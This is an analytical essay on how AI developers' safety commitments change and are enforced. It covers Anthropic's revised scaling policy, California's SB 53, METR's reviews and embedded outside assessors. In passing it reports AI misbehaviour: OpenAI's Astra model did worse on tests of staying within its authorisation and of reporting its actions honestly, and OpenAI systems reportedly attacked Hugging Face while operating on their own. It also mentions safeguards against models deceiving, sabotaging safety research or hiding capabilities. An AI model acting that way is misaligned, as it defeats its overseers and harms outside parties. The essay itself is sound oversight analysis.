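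| AI research threshold narrowed (3.4) | A week before the cut-off date for an assessment | Goalpost shift, disclosed |

Some of these changes had good reasons. Anthropic excluded insiders from the ASL-3 standard because it was concerned about large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, and a few dishonest employees would hardly affect that risk. But it could have applied the old standard to Opus 4, reported falling short on insiders, and then changed the standard.

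The promise to pause is the hardest case to classify. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Because it announced the change before it had a model that would have forced it to pause, the change falls just outside the definition. People who supported the company or took jobs there because of the promise can still fairly say that Anthropic broke it.

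Removing AI R&D-4 is a much clearer case. If a model had crossed that threshold, Anthropic would have had to argue in writing that it had dealt with the risks from models pursuing their own goals. The public may have lost little information, because Anthropic had already started publishing reports on that danger voluntarily, but the company no longer had to answer a question it had been finding hard to answer.

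### Defining a doubling

The surviving threshold for AI research also changed twice within five months. Anthropic counts it as met if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or if the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. A doubling means two years of normal progress in one year. For example, if gains in computing power and efficiency together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81.

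The February wording could also have referred to doubling the productivity of researchers, a reading Anthropic ruled out in April. Its website called this a minor update that didn't significantly change the policy, though the changelog mentions "some substantive changes". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a post based on a simple economic model, estimates that researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast to keep overall progress at double its old pace. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. Even if they exaggerate by a factor of five, their productivity has more than doubled, so Anthropic would have passed the threshold under the reading it ruled out.

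In July, Anthropic added that the threshold isn't met if progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would be far slower without AI. Its August Risk Report assessed the models it had on 15 July, a week after the change took effect, and put the acceleration at less than double. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that these models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version, though most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. When the figure is that close to 2, a small change in the definition can determine whether the threshold has been crossed.

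The July change didn't delay a declaration for long. On 10 November, in an amendment to the prospectus for its stock market launch, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement. Outsiders can't check the forecast, because the prospectus doesn't state how much acceleration Anthropic expects or when.

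This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view that a company will admit to crossing a threshold more readily if the consequences are mild. But companies that sell shares can face legal penalties for misleading investors, which could explain the disclosure just as well.

The consequences are milder than under the old policy, which would have required Anthropic at this level to have security against state-backed hackers, pause, or invoke the exception for competitors. Anthropic now plans to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, examine its models' behaviour more systematically, and report on its progress.

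### Exceptions for competitors

Version 3.0 also reversed how Anthropic accounts for its competitors. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could weaken them if others had none. It now starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if others do, or if it has a clear lead.

This shifts the burden of proof. Anthropic once needed evidence about a dangerous competitor before it could lower its standards. Version 3.4 requires it to delay a highly capable model until the risk is contained in only two cases: when it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have one has contained the risk and that Anthropic's own protections are weaker. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, so uncertainty, which used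 to favour keeping the safeguards, now favours going ahead. It says it would "strongly consider" a pause in other cases but doesn't commit to one.

Other leading developers have similar exceptions. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and conclude that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the other company's. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 described some protections as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that the company's adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic reached much the same position a year later, but this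 was a bigger change for Anthropic because it had promised more.

OpenAI's exception is the easiest of these to check, since outsiders can usually see whether a competitor has released a system. Anthropic's 2024 exception could apply when a competitor was only "about to" reach a threshold, which outsiders can't easily see. But in every case, the company that wants to use the exception decides whether it applies.

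When one company uses these exceptions, it can also give others grounds to use theirs. Suppose company A weakens its safeguards because a careless newcomer has none. Company B can then cite A, a respected developer, as well as the newcomer to justify weakening its own. If a third company has promised to match the industry's best practice, the standard it has to match has fallen. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than its competitor limits this, but only if the worst competitor has at least some safeguards.

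### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and in Codex, its programming tool (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). The company said it did so because Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its actions (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

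The decision shows that a leading developer will sometimes give up a planned release because of a safety test. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, but its public explanation is fairly easy to believe, because companies have little reason to invent a failure that makes their own product look deceptive.

Outsiders still can't check the standard itself. "The bar" could have been a score that OpenAI fixed months earlier, a rule that no model may do worse than the one before it, or a judgement that managers made after seeing the results. Each would have led to the same announcement. One cancelled model also doesn't show how OpenAI treats borderline cases, since a model that narrowly failed and came out anyway wouldn't make the news. To make the standard checkable without revealing its tests, OpenAI could publish a hash of the pass marks before testing each model, then publish the pass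 marks and scores together, whether or not it releases the model.

The case also shows a gap in policies based on capability thresholds. Most thresholds cover what a model can do, and Astra's reported failures were in how it tended to behave. A model could stay below every capability threshold and still deceive its users more than the previous model did.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for this decision and for recently pausing development of other models, but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. If OpenAI had released Astra, the public might never have learned that it had fallen short.

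### Why a sensible promise becomes costly to keep

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best choice when made but no longer the best when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose a promise to pause earns a company $10 billion worth of trust, which helps it recruit staff and win customers. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance it will have to pause, at a cost of $30 billion. The expected cost is 0.2 × $30 billion = $6 billion, so the promise is worth making even if the company intends to keep it.

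Then a model crosses the threshold. The company has already had the $10 billion, and now has to choose between losing $30 billion by pausing and losing, say, $12 billion in reputation by breaking its word. It will be tempted to break its word. More generally, a company that looks only at its own costs keeps the promise if

cost of breaking it > cost of keeping it.

Anyone who could estimate these consequences beforehand would have expected the company to break its promise, and so wouldn't have trusted it. A company that wants to be trusted is therefore better off if it can increase the penalty for breaking its promise.

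A pause also tends to cost a company more as it grows, and few people in 2023 could have known how expensive the promise to pause would become. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the authority to stop a release would survive a missed revenue target. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't slow down on its own and expects to lose to its rivals unless it can automate AI research.

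A company may also change its mind for good reasons. It may learn that a pause would let someone more dangerous take the lead, as Anthropic now argues. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company believes this or just wants the money, because it would give the same explanation either way. It would help if the company wrote down beforehand what evidence would justify breaking the promise. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has a private document on the circumstances in which Anthropic should pause even if nobody else does. If he published its hash now and the text later, people could check whether any of those circumstances had arisen and what the company had done.

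Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to keep going almost regardless of the risk, and has himself promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it ever pauses for an extended period at a significant cost. The promise would be better if he specified how long and how costly the pause would have to be.

Developers can make promises easier to keep by promising less. A promise to delay one model by a few months is more believable than a promise to halt all development because keeping it harms the developer far less, but it also protects against less. A larger promise needs a larger penalty for breaking it, and a developer can't credibly set that penalty if it can also waive it.

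## Who holds developers to their commitments

Outsiders can save a copy of a developer's commitment that the developer can't edit, judge whether the developer kept the commitment, and penalize the developer for breaking it. Few outsiders can do all three. A web archive only saves the text, an evaluator can publish a verdict but can't fine anyone, and a state prosecutor can sue but may never see the test results.

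### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which has applied since 1 January 2026, legally requires large developers of the most advanced AI models to follow their own safety frameworks. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. It has to describe how the developer defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk and how it applies safeguards based on the results.

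Developers must review the framework at least once a year, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). If a developer makes a material change, *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) gives it 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. The justification doesn't have to be good, and a developer could apparently loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change four weeks later.

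The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. According to the law firm Steptoe, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, and whistleblowers who suffer retaliation can sue.

A single penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Unless a court counted many violations, the penalty would hardly affect a company's decision whether to accept a pause costing $30 billion, as in the earlier example. Bad publicity from a lawsuit might matter more.

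### A company can still write a weaker policy

A law that requires a company to follow its own policy still lets it write a weaker one. Suppose one company promises to withhold its model if it answers at least 50 of 100 dangerous questions correctly, then releases it after a score of 52. Another promises only to "consider the results" and releases a model that scored 90. Only the first company has broken the law, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

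Anthropic wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its scaling policy, though it says much of the framework reflects practices it had followed for years under that policy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, calls the framework weaker and says it contains no binding provisions on models used only inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Amodei also pointed out that Anthropic had supported SB 53 and argued for a stronger version.

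Having two documents makes it less clear what the state can enforce. If a promise appears only in the scaling policy, Anthropic could argue that the duty to comply doesn't cover it, although misleading the public about it might still be illegal.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and also requires developers to publish frameworks. It gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

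Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same day. It is the first state law to require large developers to undergo annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor can find a breach that no employee has reported. But auditors who check only whether a company followed its own framework will pass a company whose framework requires very little.

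In the European Union, developers can choose whether to sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), but the AI Act's duties bind them either way. Signatories agree to give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, and to keep a changelog that explains each revision. The regulator therefore has its own copy if a developer later replaces the public one. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

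### The GPT-5.3-Codex allegation

In February 2026 the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The dispute concerns a clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that, according to Fortune (2026), requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* that this was the first model it was treating as High in cybersecurity, although it had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

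The Midas Project interpreted a High rating as enough to require the safeguards, which OpenAI didn't appear to have put in place before release. OpenAI replied that a model needs them only if it has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify the intent in the safety report released with the model.

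OpenAI's reading is plausible, since a model that can't work alone for long has less opportunity to go rogue. But OpenAI published the clarification only after it had a model that would need the safeguards under the other reading. If it had published it a few months earlier, the two sides would have had to argue only about whether the model was autonomous. The framework should also state whether treating a model as High out of caution has the same consequences as finding that it is High.

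Under SB 53, OpenAI owed the public a new text and a justification only if the clarification materially changed the framework, rather than explaining what it already meant. No court or regulator appears to have ruled publicly on the allegation, so there is still no authoritative reading of the clause.

Critics raised a similar question in July, after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that it looked "awfully like" a model OpenAI was using internally had met the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI must have further safeguards before continuing development. The Midas Project's founder agreed, partly because the model had operated independently. The incident shows why the framework needs a definition of autonomy and someone other than OpenAI to apply it, although it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex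 was autonomous in February.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside evaluators can judge a developer's evidence even where no law requires it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report about misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tended to agree that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July. Their main reason was the models' limited capabilities, rather than the success of safeguards or alignment training.

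METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic can fairly say that METR agreed with its conclusion, but it can't apply that agreement to a more capable model.

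Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Still, when a company has a veto, readers can't tell how many reviews it has blocked, just as they can't tell how many sealed predictions an author has chosen not to open.

An earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6 by METR (2026) also agreed that the risk was very low, but found several supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been public for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about the model, but Anthropic couldn't have had it when deciding whether to release the model. METR reviewed both the original report and a revised draft, and told readers to rely on its review of the original, so Anthropic couldn't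 improve its argument and have METR judge only the improved version.

Giving an outside assessor more access doesn't always mean the public learns more. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided extensive private data and let METR state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

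### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon promised the same. Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. All four can publish findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

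| Assessor | Access | Particular terms on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with nearly the same tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with training records, some unreleased models and approved staff | OpenAI can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable |
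| METR at OpenAI | Model versions, outputs and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None announced beyond OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, including at least one internal model, and selected safety tests | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysis of models' internal workings | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

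The details of METR's access at Anthropic come from a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). According to the report, Anthropic also provided hardware and office space.

OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

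In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. That disclosure helps readers, but Apollo might find it hard to independently establish an employee's account of a changed threshold.

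Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI and will report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire looks less like an auditor, and Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

Delays are another weakness. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could use. If the finding is that a model crossed a threshold, the report should also give the date when the assessor told the company, so that a later fix doesn't hide the original failure.

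Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. He also argues that METR isn't independent, and quotes METR's disclosure that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He wrote this a month before Anthropic announced the terms. Giving up the veto answers part of his objection, but a bank can't remove its supervisors, because their authority comes from the law.

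### What the White House Accord adds

The commitments in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, are voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

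The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the deadline for the standards. If they also help write those standards, they could favour tests they already expect to pass. No federal law makes the commitments binding, so a company that misses a date or hires a lenient auditor faces criticism and perhaps the administration's displeasure, but no penalty under the Accord. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord, without mentioning Altman's stronger promise.

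### Should reviewers hold the thresholds in escrow?

A reviewer could also keep a confidential copy of a developer's test plan from before testing until the results are in. The plan would include the questions, the pass marks, the minimum effort testers must make and the developer's promised response. If the model scored 52 and the developer then wanted to drop four "ambiguous" questions, the reviewer could check whether the original plan allowed it.

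Escrow suits tests for biological or cyber weapons, because the test questions have to stay secret. An embedded assessor with access to the test logs could also check whether the developer had already run the test in private, which a hash can't show.

No leading developer appears to have announced such an arrangement, and Transluce's published terms don't include one. The nearest equivalent is in the EU, which keeps unredacted copies of developers' frameworks, but those frameworks needn't contain every question or pass mark. SB 53 lets developers redact sensitive parts of their frameworks and requires them to keep the unredacted text for five years, but the only full copy stays with the company.

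Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outside investigators should first produce more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. This limits the usefulness of escrow, since a reviewer can't do much with a sealed copy of "the risk is low". But escrow could already work for narrower commitments, such as a score on a fixed set of tasks or the number of hours specialists must spend looking for a dangerous ability. Requiring developers to deposit a plan would also expose any that didn't have one.

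The reviewer shouldn't hold the only copy, because a developer can pressure an organisation that depends on the developer for access. A state regulator could hold another copy. The reviewer could also write some of the questions, keep them secret from the developer and deposit them with the regulator.

Escrow would be of little use to the public if the reviewer couldn't reveal the verdict. Under its current terms, Transluce could tell the board committee, but not the public, that an internal model had crossed a threshold. An escrow agreement should let the reviewer publish at least the date of the deposit, whether the model crossed the threshold and whether the developer responded as promised, even if the questions and scores stay secret.
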